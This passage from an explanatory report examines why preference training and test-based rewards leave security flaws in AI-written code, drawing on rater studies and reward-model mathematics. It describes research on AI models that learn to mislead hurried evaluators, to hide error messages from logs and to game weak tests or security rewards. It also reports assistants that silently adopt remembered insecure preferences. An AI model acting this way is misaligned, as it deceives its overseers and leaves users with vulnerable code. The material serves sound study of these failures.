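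One of the two was reviewing code for updating a user's profile. The assistant's version took the user's ID from the request instead of the login session, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile by changing the ID. The developer noticed the missing check at once. The other developer asked the assistant whether any security concerns remained, and it listed some that the developer had not considered. The remaining 12 either did not review the code for security or were satisfied with code that was still vulnerable. Years of experience did not predict who would do well, though 14 people are too few to rule out a difference. One participant admitted to being satisfied with code that would not have been good enough at work, so people may review more carefully when the result affects them.

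Bappy and colleagues also describe an experiment by Serafini and others in which developers received deliberately insecure suggestions from ChatGPT. Many developers trusted the suggestions, including those to use MD5, but security prompts and guidelines reduced how much of the insecure code they used. An instruction also helped in the results for human-written code.

People who know that security counts can still miss a flaw when it is something the code leaves out. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) told 44 professional developers that their code would be judged for security as well as function. Each developer did one task with Copilot and one without. In one task, the program had to open an encrypted connection to a server, and in the other it had to count the unread messages in a user's Gmail inbox, with the user's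 permission.

The researchers found no fully secure solution, with or without Copilot. Their standard was strict, since one omission was enough to fail, but some of the omissions were serious. After the tasks, participants rated how much they agreed that they had solved each one securely. Only three disagreed about the task they had done with Copilot, and eight about the one they had done without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

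For example, none of the connection programs checked that the name on the server's certificate matched the server they meant to reach. An attacker who intercepts the connection can present a certificate for a different server, and the program will accept it. None of the Gmail programs used PKCE, a login step that proves the program finishing a login is the one that started it. Programs without these checks still connect, log in and show the right number of messages, so a reader has to know what a secure version would contain to notice what is missing.

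### What a rater can check in a few minutes

In nine minutes, a rater can read a short function, run it, and look up an unfamiliar library call. That is long enough to spot a password in the source code or text pasted into an SQL command. A rater who knows the names MD5 and SHA-1 can also recognise them as outdated. A rater who can run the code could enter a name with an apostrophe, such as O'Reilly, into answer A and see it fail. Most of these checks take seconds for someone who thinks of them.

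More time would help less with flaws that depend on code the rater cannot see, as in the PJSIP example, or on access rules the request does not mention. It would not help much with the Django timing leak unless the rater already knew about that kind of attack.

Vulnerabilities are harder to spot in larger answers. Liu and colleagues used self-contained snippets, and the reviewers in the two code-review experiments read at most 160 lines. Coding agents often work in far larger projects, like those in SusVibes. A rater judging such work may do little more than read the agent's summary and try the new feature.

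A company could give raters more time, but even the short CodePrefBench tasks were expensive to rate. Three developers spent a combined total of about 23 minutes on the average pair, which Liu and colleagues priced at $6.10 using California's minimum wage. Skilled programmers cost considerably more, and reviewers with security training cost even more.

### Accepted suggestions and thumbs-up

Companies can also learn from whether users accept or delete a suggestion, or click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button beside an answer. These signals cost little to collect, and they come from people who know what they wanted the code to do. But users usually give them within seconds or minutes, when they know little about the code beyond whether it seems to work. Glas, Nirschl and colleagues observe in *Insecure by design?* that developers often accept an assistant's code once it compiles and produces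 the expected result.

Their example is a function that ChatGPT wrote for uploading files to a website. Suppose a user tests it with a photo, sees the photo arrive, and clicks thumbs-up. The function also accepts harmful programs, and files whose names point to a different folder, which lets a visitor overwrite other files on the server. An attacker might not discover these flaws for a year, if ever. By then other programmers may have rewritten half the code and the user may have left the company, so nobody is likely to go back and change the thumbs-up.

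People tend to discover ordinary bugs much sooner. Answer A breaks the first time someone looks up the name O'Reilly, and the programmer may complain to the assistant the same afternoon. User feedback can therefore teach a model a good deal about whether its code works but very little about whether it is secure.

Testing the code could count against the secure answer. A careful upload function accepts only certain file types. If the user first tests it with a type that isn't allowed, the upload fails, and the secure version looks like the broken one.

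Later security fixes would be more informative than clicks. A company that recorded which lines its assistant wrote could treat a fix to those lines as a delayed thumbs-down. But it would have to follow its customers' code for months or years, which many customers would not allow, and it would still learn only about the flaws that somebody eventually found.

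## Why does preference training leave unseen flaws unpunished?

Preference training bases the reward on raters' choices, so a flaw that never changes a choice cannot change the reward. Training can have no effect on a flaw, encourage it or merely hide it, depending on how many raters notice it and what the others see instead.

### From choices to scores

The usual reward model rests on a formula for paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows how developers apply it to language models. Each answer gets a score, r, and the probability that a rater prefers B to A depends only on the difference between the two scores:

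```
P(B preferred to A) = e^r(B) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))
                    = 1 / (1 + e^-(r(B) - r(A)))
```

The probability is 50% if the two scores are equal, 73% if B's score is 1 point higher, and 95% if it is 3 points higher.

Developers fit the reward model's scores to the raters' choices. For each comparison, the training loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the answer the rater chose. Suppose two answers, A and B, look equally good to every rater, so each wins half the time. If their scores are equal, the loss is 0.69 on every comparison. If B's score is 1 point higher, the loss is 0.31 when B wins and 1.31 when A wins, for an average of 0.81. The average loss is therefore lowest when both answers get the same score, even if one of them would let a visitor read the whole database.

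The reward model takes the code as input and may well be able to tell A's plus signs from B's question mark. But it is trained to predict the raters' choices, and this difference doesn't help it predict them if the raters ignore it.

Preference training also doesn't penalize a flaw that both answers share, because adding the same amount to both scores leaves the difference between them unchanged. Log injection flaws are usually shared in this way.

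### A worked example

Most flaws are visible to only some raters. Suppose answer B now includes an extra sentence explaining the question mark, which makes it longer than answer A. The following numbers are invented.

A rater notices the SQL injection with probability d. Raters who notice it pick B 95% of the time. Those who don't notice it pick B only 45% of the time, because they slightly prefer the shorter answer. B's overall chance of winning is

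```
P(B wins) = 0.95 × d + 0.45 × (1 - d) = 0.45 + 0.5 × d
```

The secure answer wins more than half of comparisons only when d, the share of raters who notice the flaw, is above 0.10. Below that, the vulnerable answer wins most comparisons and gets the higher score.

The next step is to work out what the assistant does with these scores. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, partly because the reward model is less reliable on answers unlike those it learned from. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the formula for the best possible result under this penalty. Each answer's final probability is proportional to its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If A and B are the only possible answers, this means

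```
final odds of B = starting odds of B × e^((r(B) - r(A)) / β)
```

In the Bradley-Terry formula, e^(r(B) - r(A)) is the odds that B wins a comparison. With β at 0.1, training raises those odds to the tenth power. Suppose the assistant starts by writing A and B equally often. At d = 0.05, B wins 47.5% of comparisons, so the odds are 0.475/0.525, or 0.905. The tenth power of 0.905 is about 0.37, so B's final share is 0.37/1.37, or 27%. At d = 0.30, B wins 60% of comparisons, so the odds are 1.5. The tenth power of 1.5 is about 58, so B's final share is 98%.

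| Raters who notice the flaw | Comparisons B wins | B's score minus A's | B's share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45% | -0.20 | 12% |
| 5% | 47.5% | -0.10 | 27% |
| 10% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 20% | 55% | 0.20 | 88% |
| 30% | 60% | 0.41 | 98% |

Training greatly amplifies small preferences among raters, by an amount that depends on β. With β at 1, B's share would equal the share of comparisons it wins, which is 47.5% at d = 0.05 and 60% at d = 0.30.

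The 10% threshold comes from assuming that unaware raters slightly prefer A. If they had no preference, B's share would grow as soon as anyone noticed the flaw, reaching 71% at d = 0.05. If unaware raters picked B only 40% of the time, the threshold would rise to about 18%. The result also depends on how often the assistant wrote the safe version before training. If it did so only 12.6% of the time, as Veracode found for log injection, the same training would reduce that share to 5% at d = 0.05 or raise it to 89% at d = 0.30.

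The example also assumes unlimited comparisons, a reward model that fits them exactly, and training that reaches the best possible result. In practice, training usually stops earlier and an assistant can write many versions of each answer, so the exact percentages matter less than the threshold.

Reviewers notice some flaws often enough to pass such a threshold, but not others. When Braz and colleagues did not mention security, 65% of reviewers found an SQL injection but only 3% found a password in an error log. If raters noticed these flaws at the same rates and everything else stayed as in the example, training would nearly eliminate the SQL injection but reduce the share of answers with safe logging code from half to about 20%.

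DPO has the same problem, even though it does without a reward model. Rafailov and colleagues derive it from the same preference formula and drift penalty, so in the ideal case it gives the same shares.

### Votes do not measure harm

The raters who notice the flaw may care about it far more than the others care about an extra sentence, but a choice between two answers does not record how much each rater cares. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyses such cases in terms of "hidden context", which is anything that affects a rater's choice but is not given to the reward model as input, such as whether the rater noticed the flaw.

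Bradley-Terry training provably ranks answers by how often each would beat the alternatives, averaged over all raters. This voting rule is called the Borda count. With only two answers, the one with more votes gets the higher score, and a tie counts as half a vote for each.

Suppose raters give a working function 10 points, add 1 point for brevity, and subtract 100 for leaking the table. Every rater would then give B 10 points. Raters who miss the flaw would give A 11 points, and those who see it would give A -89. If the reward model learned the average of these scores, B would score higher once more than 1% of raters noticed the flaw. With the votes in the worked example, the threshold is 10%. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that ordinary regression on such scores does learn the average, but raters would need to be able to put a sensible number on the harm.

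### Raters who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general account of training with raters who have incomplete information. The result of an AI system's actions has a true value to the rater, called the return. The rater sees only some of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and judges the result by its average value under that belief, called the observed return. The paper shows that standard preference training, with unlimited comparisons, favours whatever has the highest observed return.

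In one of their examples, an assistant installs software while the rater reads a log. The assistant can add an instruction that discards error messages. If the rater tends to see a log without errors as a good sign, training teaches the assistant to hide errors. In another example, a successful installation leaves no message in the log, and the rater suspects that the assistant skipped it. Training can then favour a long, detailed log that the rater would rather not read.

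The paper has names for these effects, and each one has an equivalent in code:

| Term | Meaning | Example in code |
|---|---|---|
| Overestimation error | How far the observed return exceeds the true return, or zero if it doesn't | The cost of a leak that the rater has not noticed |
| Underestimation error | How far the true return exceeds the observed return, or zero if it doesn't | A secure upload function looks broken because it rejects a file |
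| Deceptive inflation | Overestimation and observed return are both higher than for a reference system | The assistant writes A where the reference system writes B |
| Overjustification | Underestimation is lower than for a reference system, but so is the true return | The assistant adds pages of security comments to reassure a suspicious rater |

With the points from the last example, A has an observed return of 11 and a true return of -89, so its overestimation error is 100. B's observed and true returns are both 10, so its error is 0. An assistant that switches from B to A raises its observed return by 1 point and its overestimation error by 100, which is deceptive inflation. Despite the name, the definition does not require the assistant to know about the flaw or intend to mislead anyone.

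A rater who compares A with B can read all the code but may not be able to judge whether it is secure. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) extends the theory from raters who see only part of what happened to raters who see everything but cannot judge some feature of it, such as whether a mathematical proof is correct. In this version, a rater multiplies the value of each feature by how strongly they believe it is present, and adds up the results. A rater may put a value of -100 on "lets a visitor read the whole table", but if they believe A does not do this, that value adds nothing to their judgement. When a coding agent has changed dozens of files, both problems apply, because the rater may not read all the code and may not understand the security of the parts they do read.

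The main theorem compares the system with the best true return to the one with the best observed return, which training favours. It assumes that the same events always produce the same observation, and that neither system is best on both measures. Under these assumptions, the system that training favours must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the system with the best true return.

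Observed return equals true return plus overestimation minus underestimation. The favoured system has a higher observed return and a lower true return than the truly best one, so it must have more overestimation or less underestimation. More overestimation with a higher observed return is called deceptive inflation, and less underestimation with a lower true return is called overjustification.

The theorem compares a trained assistant with the best possible one, so it does not show that preference training makes code less secure. A trained assistant can fall short of the best and still improve on the starting model. The theorem also does not predict how large the errors will be or whether a real training run will reach the optimum. It assumes that raters calculate average values and choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, which Lang and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. They argue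 that the result also applies to DPO. As evidence that real training can have this effect, Lang and Forré cite experiments by Wen and others in which trained models misled people who had limited time to judge programming tasks.

Developers could try to correct for what raters miss. In a small simulation, Lang and colleagues gave the training method information about what the rater could see and believed. In three of four cases, this produced the best behaviour where standard training had not. But the method requires a good model of each rater's beliefs, and it cannot recover information that the choices don't contain. If raters never notice the difference between a login function that leaks usernames through its timing and one that doesn't, developers cannot tell from their choices whether they care a great deal about the leak or not at all, even with more comparisons from the same raters.

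### Functional tests have the same blind spot

Reinforcement learning scored by tests does not need raters, but ordinary functional tests also fail to distinguish A from B. GRPO, the method that compares several answers to the same request, shows exactly what happens. It comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, and is now common in training for code. Each answer in the group receives an "advantage", which determines how strongly training pushes the assistant toward or away from it. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) gives the formula:

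```
advantage = (reward - group average) / group standard deviation
```

Suppose the assistant writes A twice and B twice, and the tests look up only `alice` and `bob`. All four answers pass and earn a reward of 1. Because every reward equals the group average, the assistant learns nothing from the group. Some developers discard such groups. In *SecureVibe*, a study of security training for coding agents, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) keep only groups in which the rewards differ and at least one is positive.

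If the assistant also makes ordinary mistakes, the tests can push it toward A. In Python, the comma in `(name,)` is easy to forget, and without it the lookup of `alice` fails with an error in the built-in SQLite library. Suppose one of the two B answers has this bug. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with an average of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The two A answers and the correct B answer each get an advantage of 0.58, and the broken B answer gets -1.73. The advantages add up to 1.15 for the A answers and -1.15 for the B answers. A better-trained assistant would make this mistake less often, and the effect would fade. But whenever a secure method is harder to get working, functional tests will penalise its failures without rewarding its security.

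Adding security tests lets training penalize code that works but is insecure. SecureVibe gives a reward of 0.5 to code that passes only the functional tests and 1 to code that also passes the security tests. With two A answers that pass only the functional tests and two B answers that pass both, the average reward would be 0.75, and each A would get an advantage of -1 and each B an advantage of 1. This works only if the assistant sometimes passes both kinds of test. During training, it never did so on tasks involving dangerous file uploads (CWE-434), so it had no successful attempts to learn from.

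Rewarding an agent only for passing functional tests also gives it no incentive to keep working once they pass. Wang and colleagues compared GPT 5.6 Sol with Qwen 3.5 35B on SusVibes tasks where both had produced working code. Qwen's code was secure less often, and Qwen was less than half as likely to plan or test for the relevant security risk. A reward based only on functional tests would allow this behaviour, but the comparison does not show that such a reward caused the difference, since the two models differ in many other ways.

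GRPO could push the model further toward A because it divides each answer's contribution by its length, so each token in a correct short answer gets a larger update than in a correct long one. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* finds that this favours brevity among correct answers. The effect is probably small. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that it matters little in GRPO, where the updates from correct and incorrect answers roughly balance, but more in a later variant called GSPO.

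Developers often remove the drift penalty when the reward comes from fixed checks, because a check, unlike a reward model, does not become less accurate as the assistant changes. Removing it is reasonable for the behaviour the tests cover, but it leaves nothing to limit a consistent preference for A. In the worked example, B's share at d = 0.05 would eventually fall from 50% to zero instead of stopping at 27%.

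*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) studied automatic checkers that accept some wrong answers in mathematics, structured data or code. Simple search and reinforcement learning found answers that scored highly without being correct. A functional test that accepts A has a similar gap, but the assistant has an incentive to exploit it only if A is easier to write, shorter or otherwise better rewarded.

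### A few tokens in a long answer

Even when a rater or test favors the secure answer, the training signal may be weak. The reward model gives one score to the whole answer, and GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If the secure answer wins, training makes everything in it more likely, including its variable names and explanation as well as the question mark that makes it secure. If it loses because of a missing comma, training makes the question mark less likely too.

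These irrelevant pushes tend to cancel out over many examples, so the assistant doesn't necessarily learn the wrong lesson. But it needs more examples to learn the right one, especially when the decisive tokens are a small part of a long answer, such as a one-line permission check in a large new feature.

*Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) tries to fix this by comparing a secure and an insecure version of the same program and applying the preference loss only to the tokens that differ. The full method, which also trained the model to explain the risks before writing code, cut security problems by 19% to 40% on four benchmarks. It strengthens an existing security signal, but someone must first identify which version is secure, and raters who miss the flaw cannot do that.

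### No pressure, the wrong pressure, or pressure to look secure

If raters and tests treat the secure and vulnerable versions alike, preference training doesn't push the assistant toward either one. Developers in the study by Liu and colleagues rated 73.9% of the security pairs as ties. By the formula above, equal scores leave the odds of A and B unchanged. The assistant therefore keeps whatever habits it learned from public code and earlier fine-tuning, which could mean that it nearly always avoids a flaw or nearly always includes it.

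Training can favor vulnerable code when security has visible drawbacks. The secure version may be longer, reject a file that the user wanted to upload, or ask for an extra login step. The Django login function in SusVibes does a slow calculation that seems to have no purpose. Raters and users see these drawbacks immediately, while the benefit appears only during an attack. But the secure version is sometimes tidier or more familiar, and raters may then choose it for reasons unrelated to security.

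If raters look for security but can check only for signs of it, training rewards code that looks secure. A rater may reward a comment about preventing SQL injection, the word "sanitise" in a function name, or a well-known security library, without checking whether the code uses it correctly. Such a rater would score MITRE's example of missing authorization well because it has a parameterised query and a reassuring comment. This outcome may be the hardest to detect, since the raters' security scores would improve while the code stayed vulnerable.

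Automatic signals can cause the same problem. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, with two security rewards, one from a static analyser and the other from a model that scores code. Both rewards kept rising while results on held-out tests got worse. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* reports a cruder version of the problem, in which models trained only on the security-related tokens began writing broken or incoherent code, which an analyser can mistake for secure code.

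The same training run can reduce one flaw, leave another unchanged, and encourage a third. For example, raters might penalize SQL injection, overlook log injection, and reward code that has a comment about permissions instead of a permission check.

### Could the noticed flaws teach the model about the others?

Models generalise, so training against one flaw may also affect others that were considered separately above. If raters consistently reject code that pastes a name into an SQL command, the reward model might also learn to penalise code that pastes text into a shell command. It might even learn the raters' general preference for secure code and penalise flaws that none of them spotted.

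There is good evidence that security training can transfer in this way. In *SecPI*, Wang, Mündler and colleagues (2026) had a language model pick out 1,327 programming tasks in which a vulnerability was possible. A second model solved each task while reasoning about which weaknesses might apply, how each could arise and how to defend against it. The researchers then trained other models to reproduce this reasoning without being asked to think about security. Training QwQ 32B only on injection flaws raised the rate at which it wrote working, secure code on memory-safety tasks by about nine or ten percentage points. Training it only on memory safety also helped with injection.

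SecureVibe also improved results on types of weakness absent from its training data. On 78 such tasks from SusVibes, the share of answers that both worked and were secure rose from 7.7% to 15.4% with reinforcement learning, and to 19.2% with a method that gives the model security hints during training. Some of this gain came from writing more working code. Among working answers, the share that were also secure rose from about 37% to 46% with reinforcement learning and 50% with hints. On 140 tasks from BaxBench, reinforcement learning raised the secure share of working answers from 34% to 45%, but training with hints left it unchanged.

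The benefits of training on secure code do not automatically carry over to other tasks, however. When the SecureVibe team trained the model only to imitate secure solutions, the share of its code that was both secure and working rose from 18.5% to 27.9% on one benchmark but fell from 13.3% to 9.3% on another, although the model produced more working code on both. *Learn from Your Mistakes* (2026) tested how well training on C and C++ vulnerabilities carried over to other types of weakness. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the number of vulnerabilities in one model's code from 30 to 58, while a method that trains the model by contrast with its own mistakes reduced the number. Examples of secure code alone do not seem to be enough for a model to learn what makes code secure.

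Raters' choices are a weaker training signal than any of these. SecPI's training examples describe the possible weaknesses and how to avoid them, and SecureVibe's rewards come from tests that check for a particular flaw. Raters choose a response without giving a reason. If they prefer response B, it could be for its security, its explanation or its layout, and the reward model has to infer which from many other comparisons.

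Flaws that raters miss also produce evidence against the general lesson that secure code is better. Each time raters call a secure and a vulnerable answer equal, or choose the vulnerable one because it is shorter, the reward model learns that security did not matter in that comparison. SecPI and SecureVibe did not have to overcome many such comparisons. A reward model that fits its data well could learn both that raters dislike text pasted into SQL commands and that they don't mind a missing permission check.

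Generalisation is therefore most likely to help with flaws that resemble the ones raters notice, such as the same mistake with a different library or in another programming language. It may also help where the reward model was trained on few comparisons and relies on a broader pattern. It is least likely to help with missing checks and timing leaks, because raters repeatedly favour the vulnerable answer or show no preference in those cases.

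## How much of the insecurity comes from preference training?

Models already write insecure code when they finish pretraining. Preference training could make this worse, or it could leave the flaws in place while improving what raters notice. Nobody appears to have measured this directly for security, but one similar experiment looked at ordinary bugs.

### Training for a hurried evaluator

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training can make a model's mistakes harder for people to spot. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common name for preference training. They first fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder-7B, a small and old model by current standards, on solutions to APPS, a collection of programming puzzles with an average of 34 tests each.

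The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they instead rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each puzzle, meaning the two that the starting model passed most often. They chose this reward because people in a pilot study usually checked a program by writing two or three simple tests. The reward correlated with human verdicts almost as well as one person's verdicts correlated with another's (0.59 versus 0.63).

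Ten students with Python experience then judged programs the model had written before and after the training for a sample of 250 puzzles. They had ten minutes per program, could run it on their own tests, and earned more for correct verdicts. They did not know which version of the model had written each program.

After training, the students' approval rate rose by 14.3 percentage points, but the share of programs that were correct hardly changed. The students' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. On puzzles that both versions of the model got wrong, they approved 47.9% of the trained model's programs, compared with 29.6% before training. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so the extra errors did not come from reduced effort.

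The students' notes and tests suggest why they did worse. The starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a student wrote, while the trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five of a student's tests. The trained model's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students found them harder to follow. And they contained fewer of the mistakes that students looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

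As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the model with a reward based on all the tests for each puzzle, and had people judge its answers to 160 of the 250 puzzles. Correctness improved, and false approvals rose much less than with the two-test reward. The weak reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, therefore seems to have caused most of the problem.

This result fits Lang and colleagues' prediction that training favours whatever looks best to the evaluator. But the experiment measured correctness, not security. A wrong solution to a puzzle gives the wrong output for some legitimate input, which a student might find by luck, whereas many vulnerabilities appear only under attack. The training also used no human choices, so it resembles reinforcement learning with too few functional tests more than preference training on pairs of answers.

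### Criticism and a larger comparison

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind the experiment. They focused mainly on a parallel experiment in which a model answered questions about long stories. The training software had cut the stories so short that the model usually lacked the information it needed, and the reward model never received the story. When they fixed these problems and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared.

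The programming experiment had a milder version of the problem. The software cut off about a third of the prompts and limited each program to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read. The critics did not repeat this training, but they say in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* that they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the programming result. The original team replied in the same paper that truncation is common in widely used training software. The control model, which was trained on all the tests, is also reassuring because it presumably had the same limits and still improved.

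In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) compared weak and strong tests more systematically, though without human evaluators. Zhang trained copies of three small models on short Python tasks, rewarding one copy of each using the original tests, about three per task, and another using a newer set of about 105 per task. Zhang then scored both copies on new tasks with the larger set. For the main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, the copy trained on the larger set scored only 0.2 points higher, and a true gap of more than 0.75 points is statistically unlikely.

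Zhang reviewed 2,821 programs that were rewarded for passing the weak original tests but failed the newer ones, and confirmed that about 48% were wrong. But such programs did not become more common during training, and the untrained models already made the same mistakes. Zhang interprets this to mean that the reward preserved existing errors and did not teach the models to exploit the tests.

Wen and colleagues may have found a larger effect because they deliberately used the two easiest tests, on much harder problems. Zhang's result is probably the better guide to a vulnerability that no test detects and that does not otherwise affect the reward. The model would keep writing such a vulnerability about as often as before.

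### Security before and after training

The most direct evidence would be a comparison of how often the same model writes vulnerable code just before and just after preference training, but no adequate comparison seems to be public. *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (2024) comes nearest. It measured six small models before and after supervised fine-tuning, the stage that usually precedes preference training. Each model wrote 100 programs for each of 60 scenarios, and the static analyser CodeQL checked them for one type of weakness per scenario.

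| Share of programs without the target flaw | Pretrained model | After ordinary fine-tuning | After fine-tuning that included security examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1B | 55.6% | 62.9% | 92.1% |
| StarCoder-3B | 60.3% | 68.3% | 93.0% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 57.0% | 66.6% | 91.2% |
| Phi-2 | 67.1% | 69.9% | 90.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.8% | 59.2% | 89.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 55.5% | 63.1% | 89.6% |

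The pretrained models wrote the target flaw in 33% to 45% of their programs, before any rater could have influenced them. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the rate by 3 to 10 percentage points, although it was not aimed at security. The last three models in the table were fine-tuned on conversations with OpenAI and Anthropic models, which had presumably been through preference training. Imitating those models' answers made the small models' code somewhat more secure. This is weak evidence that preference training had not made the larger models' code less secure than it was after pretraining.

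The last column suggests how much room for improvement ordinary training left, but it probably overstates the benefit of the security examples, because CodeQL helped select many of them and was also used to evaluate the results. Only one of four models improved noticeably on types of weakness absent from the security examples. *CWEval* (2025) also tested whether the code worked, and found that the security-trained CodeLlama produced fewer answers that were both working and secure than the original model did.

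Other comparisons are less useful. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) includes a training run for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B without the security reward. The share of secure answers barely changed, from 47.6% before training to 48.1% after, but the remaining rewards mainly encouraged the model to stay close to its original answers, so a large change was unlikely. All six reward settings in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* include a security reward, so they cannot show what ordinary training does.

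*Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025) reports that GPT-4o wrote vulnerable code more often than its predecessor, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and that Llama 3 models did so more often than CodeLlama, which was built on Llama 2. This pattern is consistent with later training making models less secure. But the developers also changed the pretraining data and much else between generations, and the comparison covers only eight models.

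Pretraining is the better-supported source of the flaws, since public code contains many of them. *Astraios* (2024) found that larger models wrote insecure code more often, and suggests this is because they learned more from their training data, including its insecure programs. The study did not vary the training data, so this explanation is a reasonable guess.

So preference training probably did not create most of the insecurity, at least in models like these. It may still be responsible for much of the insecurity that remains in a finished assistant, because it is one of the stages where developers could have removed the problem.

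### What a reminder can fix

A model may write insecure code because it has not learned a secure method or because it does not use one it has learned. A reminder to write secure code can help distinguish these cases. If the reminder names no method and the flaw disappears, the model must have already learned how to avoid it.

Simple reminders to write secure code usually help only a little, as in Kabanov's tests described earlier. *Broken by Default* (2026) repeated 50 requests to five models, adding an instruction to follow security best practices and guard against integer overflow. The average share of vulnerable answers fell from 64.8% to 60.8%. GPT-4o improved by 8 points and Llama 3.3 70B got worse by 2, but a single request changes a model's score by 2 points, so the differences between models may be mostly chance. Authentication and cryptography code improved modestly, while flaws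 in memory allocation hardly changed.

A model that writes a flaw despite a security reminder may still be capable of avoiding it. *SecureForge* (2026) tried a prompt that asked for secure design and another that also described the type of weakness being tested. Neither reduced weaknesses as much as automatically optimised prompts did with the same models, so the models could write more secure code than they did with the simple reminders.

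Giving the model a separate step for security can help more, as Kabanov's security reviews did without any retraining. *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) also found that step-by-step reasoning and self-correction made code safer. However, *WildCode Revisited* (2025) found that the effect of changing the prompt varied between models, and that including a static analyser's findings gave the most consistent improvement.

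In the reinforcement learning study of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the full reward included a verdict on whether each answer was secure, but the model received no secure programs to copy and had to find them among its own attempts. The share of secure answers still rose from 47.6% to 54.0%, and the researchers concluded that the model already had the relevant knowledge. The gain was modest, however, so the model may lack the knowledge to avoid many of the remaining flaws.

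These experiments also bear on another possible cause, which is that users rarely mention security. Wang, Zhong and colleagues wrote four versions of 165 Python tasks, ranging from an engineer's precise specification to a beginner's vague and sometimes contradictory request. No version mentioned security, and all four were similar in length. The vaguer the request, the more often models wrote insecure code, apparently because they had to fill the gaps with their own assumptions.

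Someone who asks for a login page presumably wants a secure one, and training partly determines how an assistant handles such unstated requirements. If raters noticed when code lacked security checks and marked it down, the assistant could learn to include the checks without being asked. Insecure code that results from users not mentioning security is therefore not fully separate from insecure code that results from raters missing vulnerabilities, so the effect of reminding the assistant about security cannot simply be subtracted from the effect of preference training.

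### When the assistant remembers a bad preference

An assistant can also pick up insecure habits after training. ChatGPT, Gemini and some other assistants keep notes about a user's preferences and use them in later conversations. A programmer who turns off a security check while debugging might tell the assistant to remember that choice, then forget having done so.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory*, tested whether remembered user preferences lead ChatGPT, Gemini, Qwen and Grok to write insecure code. For each coding task, they asked the assistant to remember that the user preferred a particular insecure method because it made debugging easier. They then requested the code in a new conversation, without repeating the preference. In one case, ChatGPT normally used the modern hash function SHA-256 but switched to the outdated SHA-1 when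 it had the memory.

The memories raised the average vulnerability rate by 2.7 to 50.3 percentage points, depending on the assistant and the programming language. In Python, the increase was 13.8 points for ChatGPT and 11.3 for Gemini. Only 2.3% of ChatGPT's answers and 10.3% of Gemini's mentioned the memory.

With memory, the share of vulnerable answers that carried a warning rose slightly, from 22.0% to 27.6% for ChatGPT and from 13.9% to 15.2% for Gemini. These figures do not quite support Chen and colleagues' argument that memory weakens the assistants' tendency to warn users, which they base on warnings having increased less than vulnerabilities. But vulnerable answers became so much more common that the share of all answers with a vulnerability and no warning also rose, from about 41% to 46% for ChatGPT and from about 47% to 60% for Gemini.

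The researchers next selected the Python tasks on which each assistant had written vulnerable code only when it had the memory, 29 for ChatGPT and 28 for Gemini. They tried adding a sentence to the request that asked the assistant to consider security risks. They also tried storing that sentence as a second memory.

| | ChatGPT: vulnerable | ChatGPT: working | Gemini: vulnerable | Gemini: working |
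|---|---|---|---|---|
| No insecure memory | 0% | 72.4% | 0% | 72.6% |
| Insecure memory | 46.4% | 74.7% | 47.6% | 72.1% |
| Insecure memory, reminder in the request | 25.0% | 58.3% | 14.3% | 61.9% |
| Insecure memory, reminder also in memory | 17.9% | 60.7% | 25.0% | 73.8% |

The first row contains zeros because the researchers chose tasks on which each assistant had avoided the flaw in three attempts out of three. The table therefore exaggerates the harm that memories do in general, but it shows that the vulnerable answers on these tasks didn't come from ignorance. The reminder removed about half of ChatGPT's vulnerable answers and more than two-thirds of Gemini's, but it usually made the code somewhat less likely to work. In one example, ChatGPT added a list of permitted software packages that also blocked legitimate ones.

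A filter that checked each preference before storing it worked better. It caught all 57 insecure preferences behind these tasks, and the vulnerability rate returned to zero.

The benchmarks described earlier did not involve insecure memories, so these cannot explain their high failure rates. But the results with insecure memories show how readily an assistant will give up a secure method it knows when it thinks the user prefers something else. Preference training may have encouraged this deference, since raters tend to like answers that follow their instructions. Chen and colleagues did not test assistants from before preference training, so their results cannot confirm this.

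### Side effects of training on something else

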